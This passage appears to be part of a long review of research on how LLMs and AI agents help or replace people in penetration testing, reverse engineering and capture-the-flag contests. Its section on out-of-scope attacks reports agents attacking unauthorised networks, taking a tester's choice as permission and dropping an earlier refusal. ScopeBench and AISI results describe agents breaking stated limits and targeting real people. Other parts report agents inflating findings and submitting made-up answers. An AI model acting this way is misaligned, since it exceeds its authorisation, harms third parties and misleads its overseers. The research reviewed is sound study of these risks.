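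In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues had ten professionals and several AI agents attack a live university network of about 8,000 machines. Their own agent came second overall but missed some flaws that the professionals found. When given hints of varying detail about four of these flaws, it found each one at least once. The researchers concluded that the agent had much more trouble recognising where a flaw might be than exploiting one. This evidence is rough because the agent had only one attempt at each level of detail, but it fits the pattern in Yu and colleagues' trial.

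The argument's weak point is that Yu and colleagues ran the agent alone only once. An agent that got inside as often as the assisted testers did would still fail 35 percent of single runs. It would fail three in a row only about 4 percent of the time, so three failures would have been much stronger evidence. In a government test of another model, described in TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the model completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, after evaluators had given it initial access. Any of the other nine attempts, taken alone, would have suggested that the model could not complete the attack.

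A person may also help just by keeping the agent going. When one assisted tester's agent reported that it had run out of options, the tester told it to search more widely, and it found a way in. Another tester accepted a similar report and stopped. The first tester contributed only persistence and a vague direction, which is less than knowing where to look.

### Shared ideas and missed flaws

Twelve of the 13 assisted testers who got inside used the same entry point. Two of the three unassisted testers who got inside used a different one, and no assisted tester got in that way. One assisted tester told the agent to try it, but the attempt failed. The agent then tried other approaches and got in through the common entry point.

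At most one of the three unassisted testers used that entry point, so it may not simply have been the easiest, but three people are too few to settle the matter. People using AI also converge on the same bugs outside the trial. Under the reporting rules in the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, anyone who finds a bug with AI help must treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, has complained that people running the same AI tools on the same code flooded its security list with duplicate reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. Lin and colleagues saw much more variety among ten professionals working without their agent. Most of them found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws were each found by only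 one or two people.

Although the LLM led most assisted testers to the same entry point, as a group they produced 104 distinct findings, compared with 62 for the unassisted testers. Both groups made 46 of these findings, while 58 came only from assisted testers and 16 only from unassisted testers. The LLM therefore seems to have increased the number of correct ideas that testers acted on. A finding requires both an idea and its execution, so the counts cannot show how much of the gain came from generating ideas. But all 20 assisted testers began by handing the whole task to the agent, which suggests that many of the ideas were the agent's.

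Of the 16 findings that only unassisted testers made, 10 were High and one was Critical. That share, 69 percent, is close to the 73 percent of all unassisted testers' findings that were High or Critical, so it doesn't suggest that people find the serious flaws and LLMs the trivial ones. Some findings would also have been unique to one group by chance. Still, 20 people with the same LLM spent up to 160 hours on this network and missed serious flaws that others found without it.

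If this pattern holds elsewhere, attackers who rely on the same popular model will tend to find the same flaws. Defenders could run that model first and fix what it finds. They would have more trouble anticipating a skilled person who takes an unusual approach.

### How testers steered the agent

Assisted testers intervened between 8 and 182 times each, with a median of 44, or about once every 11 minutes. Yu and colleagues classified all 1,131 interventions by purpose and by what the agent did next. In 48.1 percent, the tester chose a target, method or priority for the next step. In 21.5 percent, the tester restricted the agent or stopped what it was doing. Only 3.5 percent pointed out an error.

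The agent switched to a different path after 31.0 percent of interventions, added a new line of attack to its current path after 3.6 percent, and otherwise carried on as before. It might have made some of those switches anyway, so approvals, in which the tester merely accepted a proposal, serve as a rough baseline. The agent switched after 10.4 percent of approvals, compared with 38.6 percent of steering interventions and 44.4 percent of restrictions. The situations also differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that testers did redirect the search.

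Most of this was help with refinement. In 54.3 percent of interventions, the tester was responding to an agent that had paused, often to report an obstacle or offer several next steps. The agent had usually produced the options, and the tester chose among them. Even then, testers steered the agent about twice as often as they just approved.

Experience helped some testers notice when an attempt was going badly. One thought an attack was taking too long and asked the agent why. The agent diagnosed the problem, changed its approach and eventually took full control of an internal machine. Another tester cut short a slow attempt and put other targets first. In another case, an agent corrected a tester who had misread how the networks connected.

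Testers who intervened more tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.70. Of two testers who each used roughly 500 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) of input and output, one intervened 14 times and scored 12, while the other intervened 83 times and scored 135. But testers also have more decisions to make as a test progresses, so a successful test would produce more interventions even if none of them helped. A third tester scored 126 with only 27 interventions, using about three times as many tokens, and the unattended agent scored 76 with none.

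### Checking the findings

Assisted testers submitted 411 candidate findings, and the experts rejected 25.5 percent of them. Unassisted testers submitted 139, and the experts rejected about 19 percent. The difference could be chance, so the LLM did not clearly make individual findings less reliable. But it greatly increased the number of findings, so the experts had to examine and reject about 105 from assisted testers, compared with about 27 from unassisted testers.

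All 20 assisted testers used the LLM to write up their results, and many of the errors arose at this stage. One report described a suspected flaw as an account takeover, although nobody had taken over an account. Another tester, writing about the same flaw, told the agent to make clear that the attack was incomplete. A third submitted a report that attributed stolen credentials to the wrong machine. After long sessions, agents also left out earlier results, which they added when testers asked them to check.

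Lin and colleagues found a wider gap between people and agents working alone. Their ten professionals made 71 submissions, 69 of them valid. One version of their agent had 9 valid submissions out of 11, and the other had 6 out of 11. In one case, the agent mistook failed logins for successful ones, which a person looking at the screen would have caught at once.

False findings are a serious problem for a penetration tester, whose client has to investigate them. They are less serious for a criminal, who has no report to write and can try an attack to see whether it works. During the search, though, an attacker who wrongly believes that an agent has gained access may still spend hours planning steps that depend on it.

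### Attacks outside the permitted scope

Fifteen of the 20 testers with an LLM attacked or scanned systems without permission, compared with 2 of the 20 without one. A professional who does this may break a contract or the law, and the systems at risk may belong to someone who never agreed to a test.

Four assisted testers made 87 percent of the 505 out-of-scope attempts, between 85 and 133 each. Without those four and their partners, the figures are still 11 of 16 assisted testers and 2 of 16 unassisted ones, so a few careless people do not explain the difference.

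Greater opportunity may explain some of the out-of-scope attempts. More assisted testers got inside, where they could see more networks, and an agent takes more actions in eight hours than a person does. But the unattended agent made 73 out-of-scope attempts without getting inside, so inside access was not necessary for them.

In the logs, agents tended to become less strict about the limits of their permission as a test went on. One agent discovered a network outside the permitted scope and tested it without asking. Another offered an out-of-scope network as one of several options and treated the tester's choice of it as authorisation. It continued even after recognising that the network was not on the original list. In a third case, the agent refused to go out of scope but went ahead later in the same test.

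Agents also cross boundaries when nobody is directing them. For *ScopeBench* (2026), Caldwell, Harley and colleagues gave eight models 30 security tasks that could be finished only by breaking the stated limits. The models broke the limits in an estimated 13 to 66 percent of runs. These figures are closer to an upper bound than a typical rate, because real tasks usually have a permitted solution. Writing the limits as a formal document instead of a casual message made no consistent difference. In AISI's *Incident Report*, agents with open internet access went beyond the intended test in 10 of 122 runs, and some targeted real people and organisations.

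Lin and colleagues saw no out-of-scope activity. One member of the team watched the agents at all times and could stop them, and the university's IT staff monitored the network. The agents and models were also different, so the monitoring may not be why the agents stayed in scope. Yu and colleagues recommend technical barriers that block forbidden targets, since one instruction to an agent can set off more actions than a person can follow.

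Although a criminal has no permitted scope to respect, the same behaviour could still hinder an attack, because an agent that strays onto unrelated systems wastes time and gives defenders more chances to notice it.

### What practitioners say about LLMs

Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, of whom 159 had used LLMs for such work in the past year. Respondents reported how often they used an LLM for each of six activities, and whether they thought it could do the activity alone or with only limited checking. The figures for three of the activities are below.

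| Activity | Used an LLM in more than a quarter of cases | Thought an LLM could do it almost or entirely alone |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing flaws and choosing a direction | 92.9% | 44.2% |
| Extending an attack after the first break-in | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Verifying flaws and their impact | 79.5% | 36.8% |

Of the penetration testers, 90.3 percent used an LLM in more than a quarter of cases when writing and running attacks, the activity closest to variant generation.

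In all three rows, the second figure is a little under half of the first, so respondents did not single out one activity as most needing a person. If anything, they trusted LLMs slightly more with choosing a direction, where the trial suggests people contributed most. Both results can be true because an LLM may choose well most of the time and still get stuck on the occasions that decide whether an attack gets inside. Of the 159 users, 69.2 percent said they had to intervene at key decision points, and 13.2 percent said they did not have to intervene at all.

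The problems people reported varied with how much they delegated. Of the 18 who used LLMs mainly for help with small pieces of work, 10 complained that the LLM misunderstood the target or the direction of the attack. Of the 60 who mainly handed over a whole goal, 26 complained that the LLM went beyond its scope or safety limits, which was the most common complaint in that group. Respondents could name only two problems, so a complaint may be less common in one group simply because other problems seemed more pressing.

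Fear of losing control was also the main reason for keeping people involved. Asked to imagine an LLM that could do all the technical work, 85 percent still wanted a human involved. Of those, 65.5 percent wanted a person to control risks and boundaries, and 40.8 percent wanted one to make decisions about the attack or understand the target.

The survey measures opinion, and its sample was far from representative. Respondents volunteered through security communities, and people enthusiastic about new tools may have been more likely to answer. About 96 percent of the responses came from internet addresses in mainland China, where the available models, tools and rules differ from those elsewhere.

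### One network and one model

The trial's result on internal access depends heavily on a single flaw, because 12 of the 13 assisted testers who got inside used it. On an otherwise identical network without that flaw, some of the 12 would probably have found another way in, but perhaps only a few. On a network with several flaws of the kind this model recognises, almost everyone might have got in. The trial had enough testers to estimate how reliably people with this LLM find this entry point, but it gives much less evidence about how often LLM help would get people into networks in general. Estimating that would require testing many different networks.

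The researchers checked the model for prior knowledge of the test network. They asked it about the scenario by name, then asked six questions about details they had withheld from participants. It answered none of the six correctly. This makes it less likely that the agent relied on memorized information, though a model can sometimes use information that it fails to produce when asked directly.

The trial also provides little evidence about who benefits most. Matching kept experience balanced between the groups, but Yu and colleagues did not compare gains across experience levels, and only one of the 20 pairs was at the lowest level. All participants could already carry out some kind of test, so the results don't indicate how the same agent would affect a beginner who might not recognise a dead end.

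The division of labour between tester and agent may not last. Yu and colleagues wanted to study widely accessible help, and stronger models can already make more of the choices themselves. According to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, AISI found that this Anthropic model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks autonomously once evaluators directed it to. With such a model, a tester's advice about where to look next might add little, or even lead the agent away from a better path.

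## Reverse engineers with and without an LLM

Yu and colleagues' testers attacked a running network and could watch how it responded. Reverse engineers often have only a finished program, without its source code, and must study it to work out what it does. Turning source code into a runnable program removes the comments and most of the names that explained it. A decompiler, the standard tool for this work, converts the program back into rough code, but a function once named "check answer" may be labelled "function 41". The engineer reads the function, works out its purpose, renames it and moves on to the code connected to it. Mandel, Choksi and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do*, a law paper about AI's effect on the field, call this "slow, tedious, and meticulous work".

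Attackers need this understanding for ideation, because they cannot guess where a program fails without some notion of what it does. Suppose the tester of the quiz program obtains a copy and finds a function that deletes short, common words before looking up an answer. The tester can then guess almost immediately that the program ignores "not", while an outsider would have to pick that idea from dozens of others. Understanding still isn't enough by itself, since the tester has to notice that "not" is one of the short words and that losing it matters.

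### An experiment on understanding

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) measured how much LLMs help with this work. They recruited 24 self-described experts, who averaged six years of experience, and 24 self-described novices, who averaged two. The novices were therefore well past the beginner stage.

Each participant studied two small programs of similar difficulty, a server and an encrypted file manager, each with under 500 lines of original source code. They had LLM help with one of the two, chosen at random. For each program, they had to explain in writing how someone could read a protected file. They could not run the programs, so they could not try an attack, learn from the response and vary the next attempt. The experiment therefore covers understanding and ideation but almost none of the later stages of a search.

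The researchers recorded 109 hours of work and 1,517 LLM queries. They scored each explanation out of 8, with one point for each of seven facts about the program and one for a fully correct solution. They then divided the score by the minutes spent to get an "understanding rate".

Participants could choose among GPT-4o (the default), GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Pro, all of which are now old. They used the LLM inside the decompiler, where they could ask it about the function on the screen or chat with it freely.

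### Novices and experts

Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without the LLM and 0.07 with it, a gain of 98.55 percent before rounding (p = 0.03). Experts, who averaged 0.08 over the whole study, gained slightly with the LLM, but the gain was not statistically significant. Less skilled people gained more, which matches the direction of RAND's trial.

Basque and colleagues conclude that assisted novices reached expert level, because their rate did not differ significantly from the experts'. This is weaker evidence than the novices' own improvement, because a test with 24 people in each group could miss a sizeable gap. Several of the same researchers later acknowledged the general problem in a follow-up study, *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026): "A difference test cannot show that two groups are the same." For the same reason, the experts' result is compatible with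 a moderate gain or none.

Speeds also varied widely around the average. Five of the ten fastest participants with the LLM were novices, but so were nine of the ten slowest. The fastest ten averaged 0.17 points per minute. If the five novices among them matched that average, they accounted for about half of the novices' combined rate, so a typical novice with an LLM may still have been much slower than a typical expert.

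A higher rate can also come from working faster or from understanding more, and the difference matters to an attacker. A novice who scores 3 points in 75 minutes has a rate of 0.04 points per minute. The rate rises to about 0.07 if the novice scores the same 3 points in 43 minutes, or 5 points in the original 75. The faster novice saves 32 minutes but understands nothing new, while the novice who scores 5 points may learn the fact that makes an attack possible.

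### Which features helped

The features came from a survey of 153 reverse engineers before the experiment. While 63.7 percent of respondents used LLMs to summarise functions, only 17.1 percent used them to look for vulnerabilities. About two-thirds found LLMs useful some of the time, and roughly a quarter found them clearly useful. The researchers sought out people who already used LLMs for this work, many through personal contacts, so reverse engineers in general may be less enthusiastic.

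| Feature | Queries | Result in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a function | 625 | Faster understanding when the person then renamed the function or corrected its data types |
| Suggesting a function name | 328 | More accurate than people on standard algorithms, no clear difference elsewhere |
| Suggesting variable names | 287 | Faster understanding when the person then renamed the function |
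| Looking up documentation | 84 | Popular with some participants, but no clear effect |
| Identifying known algorithms | 84 | No clear effect as a separate feature |
| Free chat | 75 | No clear effect; used mostly for background questions and documentation |
| Flagging vulnerabilities | 34 | More use went with lower scores |

LLMs were best at recognising standard algorithms, such as common encoding or encryption methods. They named these functions accurately 85 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for people. The paper reports this difference as significant but gives a p-value of 0.4, presumably a typo for 0.04. On all other functions, LLMs were right 57 percent of the time and people 65 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

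The most helpful pattern was an LLM summary followed by a change the person made by hand. Participants who named and annotated more of the program themselves also tended to understand it better, but names and comments inserted by the LLM showed no such relationship. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name forces a person to commit to a hypothesis about what the code does, and that automatic naming skips this step. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already understand a function find it easier to name.

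The timing of questions also seemed to matter. Nine of the ten fastest participants typically asked all their questions about a function the first time they opened it. The fastest ten averaged 1.7 queries per function and the slowest ten averaged 3.4. The researchers infer that LLMs help with first impressions and add little to later refinement. But someone who understands a function straight away has no reason to ask again, so repeated questions may result from difficulty rather than cause it. Testing this would require randomly assigning some participants to ask only one early question per function.

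### Understanding a program and finding its flaw

The LLMs did much worse at finding flaws. Participants who used the vulnerability feature more tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.35). Three participants described a memory flaw that did not exist, each after the LLM had suggested it. They spent more than twice the average time on the functions in question, and all three then handed in a wrong solution early, according to the conference slides for *Decompiling the Synergy*.

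The feature accounts for only 34 of the 1,517 queries, and people who were already confused may have been the most likely to try it. LLMs also didn't make mistakes more common overall. Of the 96 explanations, 20 contained a false statement about the program, and 10 of those 20 were written with an LLM. The false flaws probably hindered participants more than they would hinder a real attacker, who could run the program and might rule them out within minutes.

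The scoring also limits what we can infer about ideation from the novices' gain. Of the 14 facts that earned points across the two programs, 5 were the names of standard algorithms, which LLMs were especially good at supplying, and only about 4 were weaknesses an attacker could use. A novice could therefore score much faster without getting any closer to finding the flaw. Basque and colleagues compare total scores and do not report results for the weaknesses separately. The experiment is therefore good evidence that LLMs sped up novices' understanding, but poor evidence that they improved novices' ideas about where to attack.

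### Why experts gained so little

Experts made 728 of the LLM queries, nearly as many as the novices' 789. Afterwards, 44 of the 48 participants agreed that the LLM had helped them understand functions faster, so at least 20 of the 24 experts did.

They may have been right about some functions. With the LLM, experts worked through four functions containing standard algorithms more than twice as fast, but took more than three times as long on two functions specific to the program. One explanation is that experts already knew how to handle the standard parts, so those parts weren't slowing them down. If those parts took a fifth of an expert's time, handling them 2.4 times faster would shorten the whole job by only 12 percent. The experts may then have spent the time they saved on the unusual code, where the LLM was less useful.

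Another explanation is that checking the LLM's output took time. In its summary of the study, EURECOM, a French research institute that took part, describes time lost to verification and to recovering from subtle errors. It compares the result with a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which experienced programmers were 19 percent slower when they could use AI tools. Checking would explain the slow work on unusual functions, and some experts complained of false suggestions. However, the experiment did not time checking separately, so the extra minutes could equally be saved time that experts chose to put back into the work.

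The models and how people used them may matter more than either. Every feature except the chat sent the LLM a single function with a fixed prompt. These features did not follow a value through the program or test one interpretation of the code against another, which is much of what experts do. Participants could add context through the chat, but they seldom used it. The slowest participants relied on the LLM more for long functions, where the researchers think it performed worst.

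A trial with still weaker models suggests that model quality affects less experienced people too. *REx86* (Lea, Ghawaly and colleagues, 2025) gave 43 students three hours to work out the purpose of a harmless imitation of malware. About 33 percent of those without AI succeeded, compared with 31 percent of those with a small general coding model and 53 percent of those with the same model further trained on low-level code. The differences were not statistically significant, and only nine students worked without AI, so the evidence is weak. But it fits the idea that an LLM has to be fairly good before it helps anyone with this task.

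### Newer models on the same programs

Doria and colleagues gave the two programs from the original experiment to nine newer models, which worked alone as agents. The agents used the same decompiler and, as before, could not run the programs. The researchers scored the agents on the same seven facts, without the extra point for a full solution.

| | Server: score of 7 | Server: minutes | File manager: score of 7 | File manager: minutes |
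|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 75.0 | 5.5 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 10.5* | 6.0 | 11.1* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 10.5* | 6.0 | 11.1* |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 10.5* | 6.2 | 11.1* |

*Average for the three models together.

This time the researchers used a suitable test, and could rule out that any of these three models was more than one point worse than the best people. The other six models did not pass on both programs. GPT-5.5 Pro earned 34 of 35 points in its five runs on the server, so it must have recognised every listed weakness in at least four of them. The failure to find flaws in the first experiment therefore looks like a limit of 2024 models, at least for programs this small.

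A serious doubt is that some of the models may have seen the programs and their source code, which were public before those models finished training. The scoring criteria and the participants' explanations were never public, so the models are less likely to have memorised answers, but they could still have known the code beforehand.

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) avoids this problem with SRE-Bench, whose tasks are built on 19 programs that its researchers wrote from scratch. The programs average about 17,000 lines, far more than the two in the experiment. Mandel and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 fully solved only 4 percent of the tasks, although its Pro version had matched the best people on the experiment's two programs. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 56.9 percent even though it refused some tasks, and 88.0 percent on the first attempt without its safeguards.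 Autonomous agents were weak at reverse engineering in the live hacking competition described in the next section, but results even a few months old are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

The best agents also reread much less than people did. On the server program, about 86 percent of the best people's function views were repeat views, compared with 8 percent for the three strongest models. People revised their understanding of the program as they went back and forth. The agents read nearly everything once and kept it in their working memory. This works only if the program fits in that memory, and Doria and colleagues found that the code of 39.1 percent of a sample of Windows applications would overflow even a memory of a million tokens. For those applications, an agent or the person directing it has to choose what to read.

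None of these studies repeats the original comparison with newer models, so the finding that experts gain almost nothing applies to chatbots from 2024. An expert could now give an agent a small program and get a good account of it in about 11 minutes, which would save a lot of time even if the expert added nothing.

One of the researchers behind the first experiment describes such a change in *LLMs Have Reshaped How We Think About Decompilation and Collaboration*, a post for Hex-Rays, which sells a decompiler. At a qualifying round for a major hacking contest in 2026, nobody on the researcher's team of about 40 had a decompiler open, because their agents were doing the reading. The team members spent most of their time suggesting broad directions, rejecting attacks that did not work, and repairing the agents' tools. When agents got stuck on the harder challenges, the team had trouble telling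 where the agents were stuck and which of their findings to trust.

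## A live hacking competition with recorded prompts

The reverse engineering experiment measured how fast people understood a program, but gave them nothing to attack. A hacking contest gives people targets, and if the organisers save every prompt, researchers can also see how people used the model. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied a 24-hour university CTF held in 2025. Students at William & Mary, the host, heard beforehand that the contest would also serve as a live research study. The organisers wrote 17 new challenges for it, so nobody could look up a solution. Nine easy challenges were worth 300 points each, six medium ones 500, and two hard ones 1,000, for a total of 7,700.

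Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study. Most were undergraduates, 17 had never entered a CTF, and 22 rated their knowledge of the field as novice or lower. Each could use CTFriend, a chat assistant the researchers built on three Claude models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and the much weaker Haiku 3.5). Participants ran any suggested commands on their own machines and submitted the answers themselves.

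### What the logs record

A scoreboard lists who solved which challenge and when, but not how. A player who worked out the flaw and one who pasted the challenge into a chatbot both get 300 points, while a player who had the right idea but got one detail wrong gets none. Chat logs can show these differences, and CTFriend saved 2,299 messages from 168 conversations with 38 participants.

One researcher coded all the logs, which took more than 170 hours. The coder drafted a list of codes on a sample of logs until 50 user messages in a row needed no new codes, refined the list on 40 logs, and then made no further changes to it. Some codes describe a single message, and others describe an "episode", meaning one task that a user set. At least three weeks later, the coder labelled 50 logs again without seeing the first labels. A code from one pass appeared in the other about three-quarters of the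 time. This tests only whether the coder was consistent, and a second person might have read the same messages differently.

Tang and colleagues did not sort their codes by search stage, but several fit one or more of the stages fairly well.

| What the coder saw | Times coded | Closest stage |
|---|---|---|
| User asks for information or an explanation | 402 | Onboarding |
| User adds knowledge of the field to steer the model | 62 | Ideation |
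| User hands over a whole challenge | 210 | Ideation, variant generation and refinement together |
| User pastes in a program's output with little or no comment | 407 | Refinement, left to the model |
| User simply approves a step the model proposed | 340 | Refinement, left to the model |
| User asks the model to evaluate a possible solution | 30 | Verification |

The logs cover only the chat, so a player who studied a file for an hour, found the flaw and then asked for help with one line of code would look dependent on the model. Codes for the model leading the work outnumber codes for the person leading it by 1,925 to 212, but 949 of the 1,925 record only that the model offered next steps without being asked.

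### Handing over the challenge

Before the contest, 80 percent of participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error. During the contest, the most common pattern was delegation, where a player typically pasted in the full challenge with a short request to solve it. Delegation had a prevalence of 38 percent. Between 41 and 63 percent of participants had expected to refine solutions jointly with the model, ask it to check their results, or reject its suggestions, but these patterns had an average prevalence of only 16 percent.

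The mismatch is real but smaller than these figures suggest, because the survey figures are counts of people, while the log figures are counts of work episodes. Someone who expected to use trial and error, and did so in one episode out of six, predicted correctly. Trial and error occurred about that often, in 120 of the 693 main interaction patterns that the coder recorded. Another 398 were some form of delegation, and in a little over half of those the participant delegated a whole challenge.

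Most participants had also said that they preferred to understand a command before running it. When they ran one, they came back with its output after a median of 23 seconds, including the time the command took. When the model proposed next steps and the participant simply agreed, the median was 14 seconds. Tang and colleagues report a rejection rate of under 1 percent for suggested commands or code. The codebook lists 23 rejections against 520 suggestions, or about 4 percent, so the lower figure must have a different denominator. Neither figure counts participants who disliked a suggestion and ignored it without saying so.

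Running a command without reading it is reasonable in a contest, where a failed attempt has no penalty and the result may teach more than five minutes of reading. The weakness was that players then pasted the output back without saying what they made of it. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the logs and thought these players were acting as an interface between the model and the computer, carrying out each round of refinement without deciding anything in it. On a defended network, running commands unread could set off an alarm before the attacker knew what they did.

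Logs from another student contest look similar. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 dialogues from teams that used chatbots in a ten-day CTF. The model led the problem solving in 29 of them, and these averaged 1.79 rounds, compared with 10.29 where person and model reasoned together. The paper reports "blind iteration" in 26 dialogues and checking of results in 19. An LLM assigned the labels, and two people who inspected 15 of them agreed with 12. The rules also required teams to find their answers with an LLM, which encourages delegation. A short dialogue may also mean that the model solved an easy challenge at once.

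Players sometimes leave verification to the model as well. In Tang and colleagues' logs, the model came close to a correct answer 30 times. The coder could tell whether the user noticed in only nine of those cases, and in four of the nine the user had not. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports early evidence of a cruder failure at picoCTF, a very large student contest. Several players reported that their agents had found made-up answers on outside websites and submitted them without checking. Some wrote to contest a disqualification, and others to ask the organisers to have the false answers taken down.

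Strong and weak teams both delegated to the model, but at different points in the contest. The highest-scoring teams tended to hand over whole challenges early on, and later broke the remaining ones into smaller tasks before giving them to the model. Lower-scoring teams began with specific questions and increasingly just asked what to try next as the contest went on or the challenges got harder. The strong teams seem to have used delegation to find out, with little effort, which challenges the model could solve without them.

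### Asking again

After a failed handover, some players handed the same challenge to the model again in the same conversation, without adding any information. The lowest-scoring and least knowledgeable teams did this after 23 percent of their handovers. Tang and colleagues compare it to playing a slot machine, since the model's output varies between tries and a player can get a lucky answer with almost no effort.

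The paper reports that re-asking succeeded 13 percent of the time, about half the 27 percent success rate of novices overall. However, its appendix defines the same 13 percent as the share of repeats that coincided with failure, and the variable's name also refers to failure. If the appendix is right, the figure is not evidence against re-asking. Either way, the numbers are small, because even if 23 percent of all 210 handovers led to a repeat, there would be only about 48 repeats, and 13 percent of 48 is about six.

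Re-asking would probably also have a low success rate if it worked as well as any other approach, because people ask again only after a failure. Suppose a model solves 80 percent of easy challenges and 10 percent of hard ones on any try, with equal numbers of each. It succeeds on 45 percent of first tries. Most of the unsolved challenges are hard, so second tries succeed only 23 percent of the time, although the model is as good as before. A fair test would take players who had just failed the same challenge and compare those who asked again with those who tried to find out what went wrong.

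Re-asking is still probably a poor way to search. It produces variants without refining them, which works only if the attempts fail independently. With a 13 percent chance of success on each try, at least one of five independent tries would succeed about half the time. But if the model has misinterpreted the challenge, or lacks a fact that only the player can see, every new answer is likely to have the same fault. Staying in one conversation makes this worse, because the failed answer becomes part of the input for the next one.

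Agents working alone failed in the same way. On an easy coding challenge, Claude Code misread part of the task, wrote a solution that failed, and then kept rewriting the same logic until its budget ran out.

### What skilled players added

Participants with more AI expertise succeeded in 62 percent of episodes, compared with 27 percent for those with less. The experienced group used recognised prompting techniques more often (66 percent against 23 percent), and their most common technique was to work through a challenge with the model in several logical steps. The model also made fewer errors for them. Refusals were rare, with 19 in all the logs, and novice AI users received 91 percent of them. Refusals were more common in RAND's trial, where half the participants with AI met them, possibly because contest challenges look less suspicious to a model.

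The gap between 62 and 27 percent is weaker evidence about winning points than it seems. An episode counts as a success if the user got what they asked for, and small requests are easier to fulfil. Suppose one player splits a challenge into four tasks and completes three, while another hands over the whole challenge and fails. Their success rates are 75 percent and zero, but neither has solved the challenge. The rates also leave out 221 episodes, a third of the total, whose outcome was unclear. Some of these may have been successes, since a player who gets a working answer has little reason to report back.

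The challenge author's review gives a better idea of what skill contributed. Players who knew the field told the model what they thought was going on, which directions looked promising and what they had already observed. One high-scoring team, for example, pointed out that a server's replies seemed to arrive with a deliberate delay. Such players also chose which results and error messages to pass on, while a weaker team pasted output with much less context. Here the skilled players were helping the model with both ideation and refinement.

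On hard challenges, players without this knowledge often got stuck. They gave the model too little information at the start, then spent many rounds improving an approach that could not work. When they no longer understood the challenge, they asked for explanations of the same material or demanded the answer. The model's suggestions then became vaguer, which made it even harder to change course.

One strong team prompted the LLM differently on two challenges. On the hardest challenge the author reviewed, recovering data from an unfamiliar device, the team asked pointed questions and solved the whole first part, getting further than any agent. On the easy coding challenge, it pasted in the task without adding anything and did no better than the agents that had failed there. General ability cannot explain the difference, since the players were the same, but the two challenges had little in common.

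### A beginner who used the assistant to learn

One participant, User 21, reported no experience in any area of the contest, and the logs support this. User 21 repeatedly asked the model for information rather than demanding answers, and used its explanations to set the next task. User 21 solved several challenges and finished with the second-highest score among participants with no experience. Afterwards, User 21 said that several of these challenges would have been impossible without the assistant, and that the main difficulty had been not knowing what to ask.

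This is onboarding, the stage where RAND's trial found the largest gain for novices. It also shows that a player who lacks knowledge doesn't have to hand everything over to the AI. Tang and colleagues saw the same pattern in other beginners who asked more questions, gave up less easily, and scored higher than their peers. These beginners might have done better without AI too, since persistence helps in a 24-hour contest.

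### The same challenges without people

The researchers also gave the 17 challenges to four agents, running each agent on each of the three Claude models. One was Claude Code, and two were research agents designed for CTFs, one from New York University (NYU) and one from the Cybench project. The fourth was a company's security agent that had done well in NeuroGrid, a larger contest. The table shows how many challenges each combination of agent and model solved.

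| Agent | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The best combination cost about $95 in usage fees and scored 4,900 points, which would have put it second among the human teams. Tang and colleagues report that it ran for roughly four hours, though the average times per challenge in their paper add up to nearly 15 hours. Claude Code with the same model scored 4,600 points, tying with the third-place human team.

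The number of challenges an agent solved depended on both the model and the software around it. No agent solved more than 3 challenges with Haiku 3.5, but with Sonnet 4.5 the agents solved between 3 and 12. The two better agents could install tools and use the command line freely, while the two designed for CTFs used fixed sets of tools that sometimes didn't suit the challenge. Lin and colleagues found a similar spread on their university network, where existing agents did worse than most of the professionals but their own agent did not.

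| Type of challenge | Average share of human teams that solved each one | Average share of the 12 agent combinations | Solved by the best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 47% | 50% | 3 of 3 |
| Forensics (recovering evidence from files) | 33% | 44% | 3 of 4 |
| Reverse engineering | 20% | 17% | 2 of 3 |
| Web | 7% | 21% | 2 of 2 |
| Other | 17% | 28% | 2 of 5 |

These gaps are much smaller than those in the paper, which adds up the differences on individual challenges instead of averaging them. The average human team solved 25 percent of the 17 challenges, and the average agent combination solved 33 percent.

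Agents did best on challenges they could solve by reading some files, writing a program and running it, which included most of the cryptography and forensics challenges. They struggled with challenges that needed many different tools or a long exchange with a running system. The two CTF agents, whose tools could not maintain an interactive session, solved neither web challenge, but the best combination solved both. Reverse engineering was the only type of challenge on which agents did worse than people on average, and the gap was small.

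There were only two to five challenges of each type, so one unusual challenge can change the results for its type. Of the three cryptography challenges, eight of the 12 agent combinations failed the one that most human teams solved (63 percent). On a logic puzzle, 11 of the 12 succeeded, compared with 44 percent of the teams.

The developers of the company's agent then had it retry the five challenges it had failed, and gave it hints or practical help as they watched. It solved two more, which raised its score to 5,700, ahead of every human team. One was a reverse engineering challenge built around a program with a graphical window, which the agent's machine could not display. On its own, the agent had used its whole budget trying to run the program. A developer told it to read the code instead, supplied a file it could not download, and later suggested that it look at more of the program.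 Yu and colleagues' testers also helped their agents reach points that the same agent did not reach alone. However, the developers had built the competition agent and knew where it had failed, and nobody checked whether another unaided attempt would have succeeded.

### Was the human the bottleneck?

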